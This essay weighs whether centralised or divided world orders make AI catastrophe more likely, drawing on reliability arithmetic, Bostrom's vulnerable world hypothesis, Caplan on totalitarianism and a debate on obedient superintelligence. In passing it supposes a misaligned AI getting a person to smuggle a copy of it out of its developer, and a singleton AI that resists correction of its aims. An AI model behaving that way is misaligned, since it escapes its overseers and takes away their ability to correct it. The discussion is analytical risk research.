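# Centralised and decentralised futures and the risk of AI catastrophe

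## What centralisation means and how it changes the size of a disaster

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether the world would be safer with power and technology concentrated in one place or spread across many places. They are worried about a global catastrophe, meaning serious harm to human well-being across the world. In the worst case, humanity would never recover. An AI system could cause such a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody meant it to have, or by helping a person who wants to do damage. In both cases, the amount of harm depends partly on how many separate governments, companies, networks and models there are, and how tightly they are connected.

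If one AI system ran every power grid on Earth, a fault in it would be present on every grid. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, describes a possible fault of this kind on a single grid, in which the AI lacks the information that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads the line and burns it out. With the same AI everywhere, a trigger common to all the grids could black out every continent at once. If a hundred different AIs ran a hundred grids instead, a serious fault somewhere would be much more likely, because there would be a hundred chances for one. But the blackout would stop at the edge of the affected grid, provided that failures do not spread between grids and that the AIs really are different. Much of the argument about centralisation concerns whether those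 two conditions hold.

### Three things that go by the name of centralisation

Centralisation of control is the degree to which a few people, bodies or AI systems make the decisions that bind everyone else. Centralisation of infrastructure is the degree to which many users depend on the same supplier, facility or service. Uniformity is the degree to which separate units share a design, so that one flaw or attack affects them all, even if nobody controls them all. Cases such as a single AI running every power grid combine all three, which is why people conflate them, but each can occur without the others.

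A national regulator that can make every utility disconnect its AI has central control over all of them, even though each utility may own its own plant and buy different software. Infrastructure can be concentrated without a central authority. A hundred utilities might choose a hundred different AI models and have no common regulator or owner, yet rent computing capacity in the same data centre, so that a fire there would stop all hundred models. Engineers call the data centre a single point of failure, a component whose failure stops or corrupts everything that depends on it. The data centre's owner makes no decisions about electricity, but starts to gain control over a utility by threatening to cut it off.

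To consider uniformity on its own, imagine that each of the hundred utilities downloads the same free AI model and runs it on its own machines. No supplier can switch them off and no authority directs them. Yet an input that makes the model misbehave at one utility will do the same at all the others. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. "Monoculture" comes from farming, where a single pest can wipe out a region that grows only one crop.

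Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against settling the matter by the farming comparison, suggestive as it is. Their main case is hiring. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten go without, whether the firms all rank applicants with one algorithm or each use their own. Sharing an algorithm affects only who those ten are. This defence of uniformity works because a firm that rejects one applicant hires another. But a blackout in one country doesn't give another country more power, so the hiring result gives little reason for reassurance about physical failures. The general caution still stands, because the harm uniformity does depends on what the uniform thing does.

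Distinguishing the three matters because fixing one can leave the others unchanged. A government that breaks a dominant AI company into ten reduces central control. But if all ten successors keep running copies of the old model in the same data centres, a flaw in the model or a fire in a data centre will do as much damage as before.

### Names for whole worlds

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) gave the name "singleton" to a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. The agency could be a democratic republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everybody follows and enforces on everybody else. One possible form of singleton is a world government, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes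 as "all humankind united under one common political authority".

In a multipolar world, several independent powers, human or AI, can each resist the others. A network-structured society consists of many linked centres of decision that cooperate by agreement or shared rules, with no centre above them all. Immanuel Kant proposed an early version in 1795, a federation of free states that would keep the peace among its members without ruling them. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources, called such arrangements "polycentric". A system is not polycentric if a central government hands out some authority but can take it back. Centres that are formally independent may also not be independent in practice. Ostrom said in her Nobel *Prize Lecture* (2009) that whether they actually function independently "is an empirical question".

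All of these describe who decides, but they don't specify whether infrastructure is shared or how much uniformity there is. A multipolar world could fail all at once if rival great powers ran their AI on chips from one factory or on copies of one stolen model. A singleton could contain many different independent agents, and Bostrom suggested that a good one might maintain different societies and regional diversity within itself as a precaution.

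### Misaligned machines and malicious people

A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Misuse happens when an AI does what a person asks and that person wants to cause harm, so it does not require misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes roughly this distinction, placing cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. Shah and colleagues add mistakes, where the AI causes harm without knowing it, as with the neglected transmission line. They also add structural risks, where harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems and changing any one of them would not have prevented it. A single case can involve more than one of these risks. For instance, a misaligned AI might recruit a malicious person to smuggle a copy of it out of its developer's computers.

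Centralisation affects the risk of misuse in two opposite ways. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, describe both for a hypothetical future AI that outperforms people at virtually all intellectual work. If a few people hold a near-monopoly on such a system and it obeys them, nobody else can check their power. If many people have access, any one of them could try to subjugate the rest. They also argue that techniques for making an AI follow instructions make it more useful to people who want to misuse it, so progress against misalignment may increase the danger of misuse, though they call this conclusion speculative. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, goes further and argues that the basic danger is the power that a superintelligent AI confers and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not the AI ever escapes anyone's control.

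Misalignment and misuse also call for counting different things. For misalignment, it makes sense to count separately developed AI systems, since training could go wrong in each one. For misuse, it makes sense to count the people or groups with access. Unlike a random fault, a saboteur chooses where to strike, and will look for the weakest of the hundred grids or for the part that all of them share.

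### One hundred units, worked through

Suppose an AI that runs a power grid has a 1% chance of failing disastrously over a decade. If one AI runs everything, there is a 1% chance of losing everything and a 99% chance of losing nothing. The expected loss (each possible loss multiplied by its probability, then added up) is 1% of the whole.

We can instead divide the supply into N = 100 equal units, each with its own AI and the same 1% chance of failure. We assume the failures are independent, so one makes no other more or less likely. Each unit is a hundredth of the supply and contributes 1% × 1/100 to the expected loss. The 100 contributions add up to 1%, so dividing the supply does not change the expected loss.

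Dividing the world into a hundred independent units, each with a 1% chance of failing, reduces the scope of damage, meaning how much of the world one failure can harm, as distinct from how likely a failure is. Everything is lost only if all hundred units fail, and the chance of that is 0.01^100, or 10^-200, which is effectively zero. Even the chance of losing ten or more units is below one in ten million. But the chance that every unit survives is only 0.99^100, or about 37%, so a small disaster is likely, with a 63% chance that at least one unit fails.

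That is a good exchange if losing everything at once is worse than losing the same amount in pieces. One reason to think it is worse is that places that escape a disaster can help others recover, and a global failure leaves no such places. A country whose grid has failed can borrow crews and transformers from neighbours whose grids still work. Bostrom listed political forms of outside correction: competitors overtake a badly run state, its people emigrate, inventions arrive from abroad, and the example of happier societies encourages reform.

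Ostrom made a similar calculation for fisheries in her 1997 essay *Polycentricity, Complexity, and the Commons*. She imagined a coast where every change of fishing policy has a one in ten chance of failing. If a single authority governs the coast, that is also the chance that a change fails along all of it. With three independent authorities, the chance that all fail together falls to one in a thousand. (Her text gives one in a hundred, which is the figure for two authorities.) The advantage depends on her condition that the fisheries be "relatively separable".

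If a failure in any one unit would destroy everything, the chance of ruin is the chance that at least one unit fails. One failure might do this if the failing AI released an engineered pathogen or seized control of the other systems. Splitting the world into a hundred units, each with an independent 1% chance of failing, raises the chance of ruin from 1% to 63%. To bring it back to 1%, each unit would have to be about a hundred times safer than the single large one.

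As a rule, dividing a system into N units lowers the risk of ruin only if fewer than about one unit failure in N spreads to all the rest, so spread must be rarer when there are more units. Let s be the chance that a failure spreads this way. For a hundred units that each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance of ruin is 1 − (1 − 0.01 × s)^100, ignoring the negligible chance that they all fail separately. If s is 10%, the chance of ruin is about 9.5%, far worse than for the undivided system. If s is 1%, it is almost exactly 1%, the same as for the undivided system.

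Next, suppose that failures don't spread between units, but a tenth of each unit's 1% chance of failure comes from a cause that strikes every unit together, such as a flaw in software that all hundred AIs include. The chance of total loss then cannot fall below 0.1%. It is about 0.108% with two units and 0.1001% with three, and the other ninety-seven barely reduce it further. After the second unit, the only useful step is to make the units less alike.

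Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure, meaning that several units fail at once for one shared reason. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that it can undo the benefit of having spare components. The usual model uses a single number, beta, for the share of a unit's failures that come from common causes. In the example, beta is 0.1. If it were 1, the hundred units would behave like one, with a 1% chance of losing them all. The hundred utilities that each downloaded the same model may have a beta close to 1, even if they look independent.

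| Arrangement | Expected loss | Chance that some unit fails | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 units, independent and contained | 1% | 63% | 10^-200 |
| 100 units, any failure spreads to all | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 100 units, a tenth of failure chance shared | 1% | about 60% | 0.1% |

### What has to be measured

Every row of the table starts from the same 1%, but the chance of losing everything ranges from almost zero to 63%. We can therefore infer little about that chance from the number of units unless we also know three other quantities.

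One factor is containment, meaning how often a failure stays where it began. This depends at least as much on the kind of harm as on how the world is divided politically. A virus reproduces itself, unlike a burnt-out transmission line, so the same division into a hundred parts could protect people from blackouts while exposing them to more attempts at a pandemic. Researchers can study containment with network models, which trace failures from one connected unit to another.

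Another is correlation, or how far units fail for the same reasons. Estimating it is partly a matter of judgement even for ordinary machinery. Under the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, engineers answer a checklist about design and operation, then convert the scores into an estimate of beta. Software adds a difficulty, since a spare copy of a program contains the same bugs as the original. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, therefore look for the attributes of software that make supposedly redundant components in digital control systems fail together. AI systems from different companies may also be more similar than they appear. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, found on tests of algorithmic fairness that systems which share training data reliably produce more similar outcomes and tend to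 fail the same individuals. That result concerns decisions about people, and experiments are needed to show how far it applies to other kinds of AI error.

The remaining quantity is each unit's own chance of failing, which the example held at 1% however many units there were, but which could in reality change with their number. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point to races, in which rival firms or states have an incentive to develop AI recklessly. If racing raised each unit's chance of failing from 1% to 3%, the expected loss would triple, and if any failure spread to every unit, the chance of ruin would rise from 63% to 95%. Ostrom's work on fisheries suggests that having more units could also lower each one's chance of failing. Local users know their own waters, and parallel authorities can copy what has worked next door, whereas a single authority has to experiment on the whole region at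 once and is slow to correct itself.

Central systems may have their own safety advantage. Hedden and Raghavan observe that when every employer uses one algorithm, discrimination is easier to find and remove, because the results trace back to a single ranking. Similarly, one inspection and one repair would cover every copy of a faulty grid AI. Suppose an operator with the budget of a hundred utilities could use that advantage to cut its system's chance of failure from 1% to 0.1%. The chance of total loss would then be the same as for the hundred units with a tenth of their failures in common, but the expected loss would be only a tenth of theirs.

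## Philosophical arguments for and against a single world authority

The philosophical case for a single world authority starts from a problem like the one in the power-grid examples, where rivals that raced each other could raise everyone's chance of failing. Separate powers can each act sensibly and still put all of them in danger. For example, two states that build missiles because each fears the other end up poorer and less safe than if neither had started. This is a coordination problem, because everyone would gain from an agreement but nobody can rely on the others to keep it.

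Bostrom argued in his 2005 note that all singletons would be able to solve coordination problems on a global scale. He named four problems that a world of independent powers might never solve. Three were arms races, a future rush to colonise space that would burn up the resources at stake, and a slow evolution towards kinds of life that nobody would have chosen. The fourth was that one state or group might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else. This last problem is a slightly odd argument for a singleton, since the group with the lead could become one. Bostrom answered that a singleton created beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. He conceded that trying to create one by force, against opponents with real power, would create other dangers.

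### The urn of inventions

Bostrom later sharpened the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back.

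Bostrom's main example is nuclear history with one fact changed. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb turned out to require kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them the secret. If the government had closed every physics department, some of the dismissed physicists would have worked out why. A ban on glass would have left old panes and fragments everywhere. Bostrom expects that people would have destroyed many cities and that governments would have turned to police raids and on-the-spot executions, and he calls this the optimistic scenario.

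Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

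The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. First, states have too little capacity for preventive policing to reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. Second, global governance is too limited to reliably solve coordination problems between states when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, people have diverse motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

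He distinguishes four ways in which a world in that condition could be vulnerable.

| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | A weapon becomes so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual is enough | "Easy nukes": bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| Type-2a | A few powerful actors can cause devastation and have an incentive to do it | "Safe first strike": whichever nuclear power attacks first can wipe out the other's arsenal |
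| Type-2b | A great many people have an incentive to do slight damage, which adds up | "Worse global warming": temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C |
| Type-0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people go ahead in good faith | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment converts the planet into an exotic form of matter |

The hidden danger is less fanciful than the strangelet example suggests. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a thermonuclear bomb would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of its two lithium isotopes would contribute nothing. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, their predecessors had correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom also gives AI as a possible real example of a Type-2a vulnerability. A company or state leading a race to build superintelligent AI might have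 to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to a rival willing to take greater risks.

He arrives at policing and governance by eliminating the alternatives. Halting technological development would mean stopping inventive activity almost everywhere, which he considers unrealistic and a catastrophe in itself. Slowing down dangerous inventions while speeding up protective ones is worth trying, but if the protection turns out to be much harder to build than the weapon, this would only delay the danger.

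Bostrom suggests that even if changing people's motives halved the apocalyptic residual, the risk from easy weapons might fall by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive a new weapon would be. It might let one person kill a million people, ten million, or everyone alive, and he treats each tenfold step as roughly equally likely. There are about 3.9 such steps between a million and eight billion. With half as many attackers, each would have to kill twice as many people to do the same damage, and a doubling is only about 0.3 of a tenfold step. Halving the residual would therefore save civilisation only if the weapon's power fell within a band covering 0.3/3.9, or about 8%, of the range.

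The remaining options are to close the two gaps in the semi-anarchic condition. To prevent Type-1 attacks, states would need to watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing one. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings as they arrive, and officers review whatever looks suspicious. He estimates that if the tags cost about $140 per person per year, watching all of humanity would cost less than 1% of world output.

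Domestic surveillance does little about Type-2a dangers, in which states themselves have an incentive to do harm. Preventing those requires an international institution that can ban first strikes and enforce the ban. Some dangers require both surveillance and such an institution. If a single malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions, one country that declined to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects their privacy, would endanger all the others. Bostrom thinks it may be too late to act once such a danger appears, since a monitoring system takes years to build and the warning might come only days ahead.

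He presents all this as one reason for stronger policing and global governance, and expressly gives no verdict on whether they would be desirable overall. He also does not insist on a world government. Powerful multilateral institutions would be enough, and so, for the purposes of this argument, would one superpower strong enough to impose a solution in an emergency. The main danger he describes is that a world order under one government has a single point of failure, because a harmful ideology or interest group that captured the government might keep control permanently.

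### Is the world vulnerable?

The economist Robin Hanson (2018) replied to an early version of the paper in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He wrote that many people in technology were claiming that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, aircraft or computer hacking, but that he had yet to see a data series that showed it. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risk, who had plotted an index of the lethality of weapons. The index rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

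This is good evidence against the idea that individuals have been growing steadily more dangerous. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom's hypothesis, which concerns a single dangerous invention that could come after any number of harmless ones. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the American armed forces at the end of the Second World War, declared "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off, although he had taught physics and chemistry. A few decades before the bomb, almost nobody suspected that two inert lumps of metal could destroy a city, and the record of past weapons would not have revealed it.

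But the hypothesis is hard to use, because no amount of uneventful history would refute it. Nielsen points out that nobody can test it in the ordinary way, since it covers all possible future technologies. He thinks people's opinions about it depend heavily on their training, with physicists and chemists readier than economists to expect nasty surprises from nature. He calls the rough opposite the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such a capability is extremely unlikely to turn up even if policing and governance stay as they are. He says most people who work on advanced technology assume the friendly version without arguing for it, as he did for most of his life.

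Nielsen also argues that whether a technology is ruinous depends on its surroundings as well as on physics, which suggests a different kind of remedy. A pathogen is less deadly when people's immune systems can respond well to it, and fire is less dangerous in a city with fire engines and building codes. One participant in the discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, used similar reasoning against Bostrom's pandemic example, arguing that very good vaccines or protective equipment would stop a man-made plague without surveillance of the people who might release it. Bostrom can reply that this works only for dangers that happen to have a cheap defence, and that he wanted protection against all of them. That reply is fair, but it makes his conclusion depend heavily on the demand for *general* protection. Someone who would settle for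 defences against the three or four most likely dangers has far less need of a panopticon.

The expected number of attackers is the population multiplied by the share of people who want mass destruction and by the share of those who could cause it. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would seek mass destruction whatever the punishment, which is over 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. They do little harm on this scale as long as hardly any of them can obtain the means. If one in a thousand could, there would be eight attackers. If each destroyed a city, the result would be appalling but might fall short of devastation as Bostrom defines it, whereas a single release of a sufficiently contagious pathogen could exceed it.

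The one-in-a-million figure is a guess, but the limited evidence shows that some people do want such weapons. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological ones. AI affects the estimate mainly by changing the share of people able to acquire them, because a capable assistant could supply skills that most would-be attackers lack.

The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) writes that the Soviet bloc had very low crime rates because its governments spied on everyone, while freer societies have put up with more crime to avoid poverty and oppression. He argues that this was easily worth it while a lone criminal could kill a few people and a terrorist perhaps hundreds or, in one extreme case, thousands. It might stop being worth it if technology removed the limit on how many people such attackers could kill.

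Hanson also worried about the drawbacks of stronger governance, which Bostrom had barely discussed on the grounds that they are well known. Hanson answered that anyone who looks for new benefits of governance in the far future should also look for new drawbacks there. Lawyers say that bad cases make bad law, and he feared that policy built around extreme and unlikely scenarios would go wrong in a similar way. For every such scenario that calls for more governance, somebody can imagine another that calls for less, and the two are very hard to weigh against each other. He did not conclude that governments should do nothing, but he wanted people to improve the quality of governance first, so that it would bring more benefits and fewer drawbacks.

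Nielsen, who calls the panopticon an extreme solution, asks whether surveillance could be designed to protect liberty and still catch catastrophic plots. He wants strong guarantees, mathematical where possible, that a system would detect such plots and leave people at least as free as they are now. Past surveillance systems have mostly had little outside oversight and no competition, and they rarely divided the work among parties with different motives. He finds this encouraging because it means designers have hardly tried the obvious improvements. So far, though, his idea is a research proposal with no working design.

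### Caplan on totalitarianism without rivals

More than a decade before Bostrom's paper, the economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The totalitarian threat* (2008) that world government could itself be a catastrophe. The chapter appeared in a book on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom co-edited. Caplan had already published its central reasoning on the economics site Econlib (2005).

He begins by noting that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Nazi Germany lasted less than thirteen years before it lost the war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives. Apart from military defeat, the weak point was succession, because such a regime depends on a leader who believes in it completely, and the next leader may not.

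Caplan argues that successors lose their zeal because their totalitarian state shares the world with freer ones. To keep up with these rivals in technology and wealth, the state must let some of its future leaders learn about the outside world, and they find that people live better under other systems. If it shuts them off instead, it falls dangerously behind.

A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so it could stagnate without being overtaken, and its rising officials would have no better society to compare it with. "Politically, the great danger is movement in the direction of world government," Caplan wrote on Econlib. Among technologies, he feared any that would help with succession. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists surveillance, behavioural engineering and longer lives for leaders among the technologies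 that Caplan thinks would make such a regime more durable. An AI system that ruled, or that faithfully carried out a dead founder's wishes, would solve the succession problem more thoroughly than any of these.

The explanation rests on three regimes, one of which ended for a different reason. North Korea has passed from father to son to grandson without opening up, despite bordering a far richer rival, so outside examples evidently do not always work. Still, the argument does establish that a world state would remove outside pressure entirely, however weak that pressure may be.

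Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. He quoted the figure on Econlib (2008), along with his admission that it involves guesswork. The estimate excludes totalitarian governments that rule only part of the world and global ones that collapse after a century or two. Anyone who accepts it and sees a 20% chance of any world government emerging in the next thousand years must believe that such a government would have a one in four chance of becoming totalitarian and lasting at least a thousand years.

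80,000 Hours thinks the risk is much lower than 5%. According to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, several unlikely things have to happen. A totalitarian regime must first come to dominate a large part of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or an existing world government, and then entrench itself. A world government set up for good reasons would already have completed the hardest part of the first step. This is why Caplan objected to uniting the world against catastrophes. He thought exaggerated fears of doom might become the excuse for a world government, and that unification could be a greater threat than whatever had prompted it.

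Bostrom considered a version of this objection. He accepted that even a well-meant surveillance system carries some risk of totalitarianism, but suggested that building one carefully in quiet times might prevent people from building a worse one in a panic. Whether it would depends on who builds each system, and neither writer offers evidence on this point.

### Errors that nobody can correct

A world authority could do lasting harm without being totalitarian. It might adopt a mistaken economic policy, or fail to recognise that some group has moral rights, and continue because nobody could make it stop. It would have no neighbours to learn from, and as Bostrom observed, it might never permit the experiments that would show it was wrong.

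A simple calculation can compare the value of correcting errors with the value of avoiding them. Suppose that a well-run country has a 1% chance each year of falling into some grave error, and that critics and competitors then give it a 5% chance each year of recovering. Over the long run, it will spend 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%, of its time in error. Suppose also that a world authority is ten times more careful, with only a 0.1% chance of error each year, but that nobody can correct it. For about the first 180 years, it is less likely than the country to be in error. After a thousand years, there is a 63% chance that it has fallen into a permanent error that affects everyone.

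The comparison assumes that people survive the error and can recover from it. If the error is a war or a pandemic that ends civilisation, the recovery rate is zero under either system, and only the chance of making the error matters. Much of the disagreement between Bostrom and Caplan arises because they have different kinds of error in mind. Bostrom is thinking of errors that allow no recovery, and it makes sense to give up some ability to correct mistakes if that makes such errors less likely. The same trade would be terrible for the survivable errors that concern Caplan.

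A world authority could also be corrected from within. One reader of Caplan's post on Econlib proposed a world constitution that divides power among several institutions, and argued that a would-be world dictator would have no foreign enemy to use as the usual excuse for emergency powers. Another answered that many countries have such constitutions and that their governments readily ignore them. He expected officials to respect the limits even less if their subjects had nowhere else to go.

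If the authority is an AI, correction from inside may be harder still. Bostrom reasonably warned against assuming that a superintelligent singleton would be as rigid or unimaginative as a large bureaucracy. But a singleton can by definition stop any challenge from within, so it would change course only if its aims allowed for that, and people who had given it slightly wrong aims could correct them only if it let them.

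### One person with an obedient superintelligence

If a superintelligence obeys people, the outcome depends on who those people are. In August 2026, two writers published an exchange on whether it would be disastrous for one person or a small group to control an obedient superintelligence. Both would prefer that nobody build one, or that the AI act on good values of its own. They disagreed about what would follow if neither happened.

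Seth Herd (2026), in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, gives a 90–99% chance of a good or very good outcome, and a 1–10% chance of a very bad one, if one powerful person gains and keeps control. These estimates assume such a ruler exists, so they cannot be compared directly with Caplan's 5%, which accounts for the chance that a world government never arises.

Herd argues that "secure power probably purifies". He holds that most people wish others more good than harm, and that past rulers behaved badly largely because they were under threat, since a monarch who lost power might see his family tortured. They also wanted wealth that they could get only by taking it from others, and they acted on false information from frightened subordinates. For example, a Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev to triple meat production and did so by slaughtering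 the animals that future years depended on. In Herd's view, a ruler with a loyal superintelligence would be safe and unimaginably rich, would have an honest adviser who knows almost everything, and could be generous while giving up almost nothing. He expects that an ordinary, mildly decent person would become better over decades or centuries of safety and reflection.

His co-author, who writes as cousin_it, expects terrible outcomes. He argues that rulers have usually treated people worse the more power they had over them. Leopold II of Belgium, for example, was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese. Settlers in the early United States did not depend on Native Americans for labour, but this did not protect the Native Americans. A ruler who needs nobody might also design new creatures that he prefers to human beings. Rulers have always liked people who agree with them, and cousin_it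 thinks they will prefer an AI adviser that does the same to an honest one.

Herd and cousin_it interpret the Leopold example in opposite ways, and the evidence fits both interpretations. Leopold had more power over the Congolese than over the Belgians, which supports cousin_it's interpretation. He also made money from Congolese rubber, which supports Herd's view that greed caused the cruelty. Separating the two explanations would require a ruler with total power over people from whom he had nothing to gain. Herd acknowledges that no ruler has ever had secure and absolute power, and that he has to predict its effects from psychology. But that psychology is based on people who live among equals and can lose their friends, jobs or freedom if they behave badly, so it provides little evidence about how someone who faced no such losses would behave.

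Herd's own account of Russian serfdom shows that greed does not explain all abuse. He says that nobles seldom abused their serfs out of sadism and that their main motive was money. But he thinks sexual exploitation was probably not rare, and wealth would not have ended it. Status, revenge and religious conviction are other motives that can outlast scarcity. Herd lists several such motives among his risks, including the wish for adulation, and expects most rulers to outgrow the worst of them. A commenter on his essay objected that he had only shown that powerful people will hurt others for a small benefit, which is what people ordinarily mean by evil. Herd replied that hurting others would no longer be profitable in the future he describes, but this answers the objection only for material gain.

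The adviser is a weak point too. Herd argues that a superintelligence would be unlikely to flatter its owner by accident, and that the owner would have to ask for flattery and would remember having asked. In a footnote he grants that leaders tend to avoid people who raise painful questions, and that this will lead them to tell their AI explicitly to be sycophantic. If so, the ruler chooses early on to give up the honest criticism on which his moral improvement was supposed to depend.

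He thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than one person if its members could gain nothing by fighting each other. For example, if one candidate in twenty is truly horrible, a single ruler chosen at random has a 5% chance of being horrible, while the chance that at least three out of five randomly chosen rulers are horrible is about 0.1%. But people who take power together choose one another, and the group's advantage disappears if its members are alike or if the most ruthless of them removes the rest.

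On the alternative, cousin_it relies on a more doubtful premise than Herd does. He would spread powerful AI among many people, and he expects defence to keep pace with attack, so that somebody else's AI finds a cure for a virus made in a basement and police drones shoot down an assassin's. This has to hold for every weapon anyone ever invents, since a single exception is enough for Herd's argument. Herd adds that catching the exceptions would require close surveillance of everybody, which would concentrate power again. For weapons too large to hide, cousin_it relies on "the big guy with the big AI" to detect and prevent them. His many small AIs therefore depend on a large one for protection, and he does not explain what would keep its owner in check.

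### States that bind one another

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues for an alternative to both a world state and a world of states that are free to arm as they like. His 2007 book *Bounding Power* traces an old republican idea that people's security is threatened both by anarchy, in which armed equals may attack each other because nothing restrains them, and by hierarchy, in which a ruler whom nobody can resist may attack his own subjects. Deudney uses "negarchy" for an arrangement in which the members restrain one another so that none is free to attack the others or able to rule them. His main historical model is the union of American states before the Civil War.

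Deudney thinks nuclear weapons have made anarchy between states too dangerous to continue, because a government can no longer protect its people from destruction by another. But a world state that owned all the nuclear weapons would be frightening to live under. He therefore wants states to restrain each other's weapons through far-reaching arms control. They might store warheads away from missiles, admit each other's inspectors to their bases, or build launch systems that need the consent of several capitals. In discussing the safe first strike, Bostrom suggested that a global institution might keep some nuclear weapons of its own in case anybody cheated, but Deudney hopes to avoid that kind of central arsenal.

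Mutual restraint is well suited to Bostrom's Type-2a dangers because a handful of states own the weapons, the weapons are large enough to inspect, and each state has a strong interest in limiting the others. It is less clear how states would achieve this restraint, given that decades of nuclear diplomacy, beginning with the failed Baruch Plan of 1946, have produced only partial disarmament. With AI, inspectors would also need to find a dangerous training run as reliably as they can find a missile silo.

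Controls on governments' weapons do almost nothing by themselves against Type-1 dangers, because the attacker is a private individual with a laboratory. States would have to extend these controls to policing, and give one another the right to check that each is watching for such people. A technique that Bostrom calls structured transparency could help. Under it, a surveillance system operates only if several independent parties give permission, and it shows each party only the information that party needs.

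Deciding how many parties must agree therefore means trading off Bostrom's concern against Caplan's. Suppose five states jointly control such a system. Each would agree to use it in a real emergency with a probability of 95%, and each would agree to abuse it with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. If all five must consent, the chance of abuse is one in 100,000, but the system fails to act in 23% of emergencies. If any three are enough, it acts in 99.9% of emergencies, but the chance of abuse rises to about 0.9%. A system that fails 23% of the time is useless against a weapon that can end civilisation, so Bostrom's argument favours requiring fewer states to consent. All these figures get worse if the five states share an ideology or depend on the same AI for advice, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

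Mutual restraint meets Caplan's requirement that rivals continue to exist. Each state keeps its own government, economy and way of choosing leaders, and officials in an oppressive country can still see how people live elsewhere. But the arrangement does not ensure that any state is free. As 80,000 Hours notes in summarising Caplan, totalitarianism could also become stable if every government were totalitarian, and governments that no longer feared outside attack might find it easier to stay that way. Even then, one of them could reform, and the others would find it hard to stop it by force because the arrangement would restrict their weapons.

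## Theories that predict a unified world and theories that predict a divided one

Bostrom, Caplan and Deudney disagree about which world order people should want. Other theories, mostly from economics and international relations, are about which one people will get. If some world authority is coming anyway, it makes sense to work on making it a good one, but plans that need a single authority are of little use if the world will stay divided.

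In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, Jebari and Adler (2025) bring together several theories that predict a unified world. They ask whether humanity is living through a "time of perils", a few centuries of unusually high extinction risk followed by lasting safety. Many researchers believe this, but few explain why the risk should ever fall. Jebari and Adler's explanation is that the world will probably acquire a "world system of governance", meaning global institutions that make war between states much less likely, settle disputes with an authority that states accept as legitimate, and make cooperation far easier.

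A world government that controls all armed force would meet this definition. So would a voluntary union of sovereign states with shared courts and trade rules, which is a network-structured society. Jebari and Adler don't say which they expect, and the difference hardly matters for their purposes because they think either would reduce extinction risk. But control would be much more centralised under the world government than in the union, and the theories they draw on predict different degrees of centralisation.

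### The bomb and the world state

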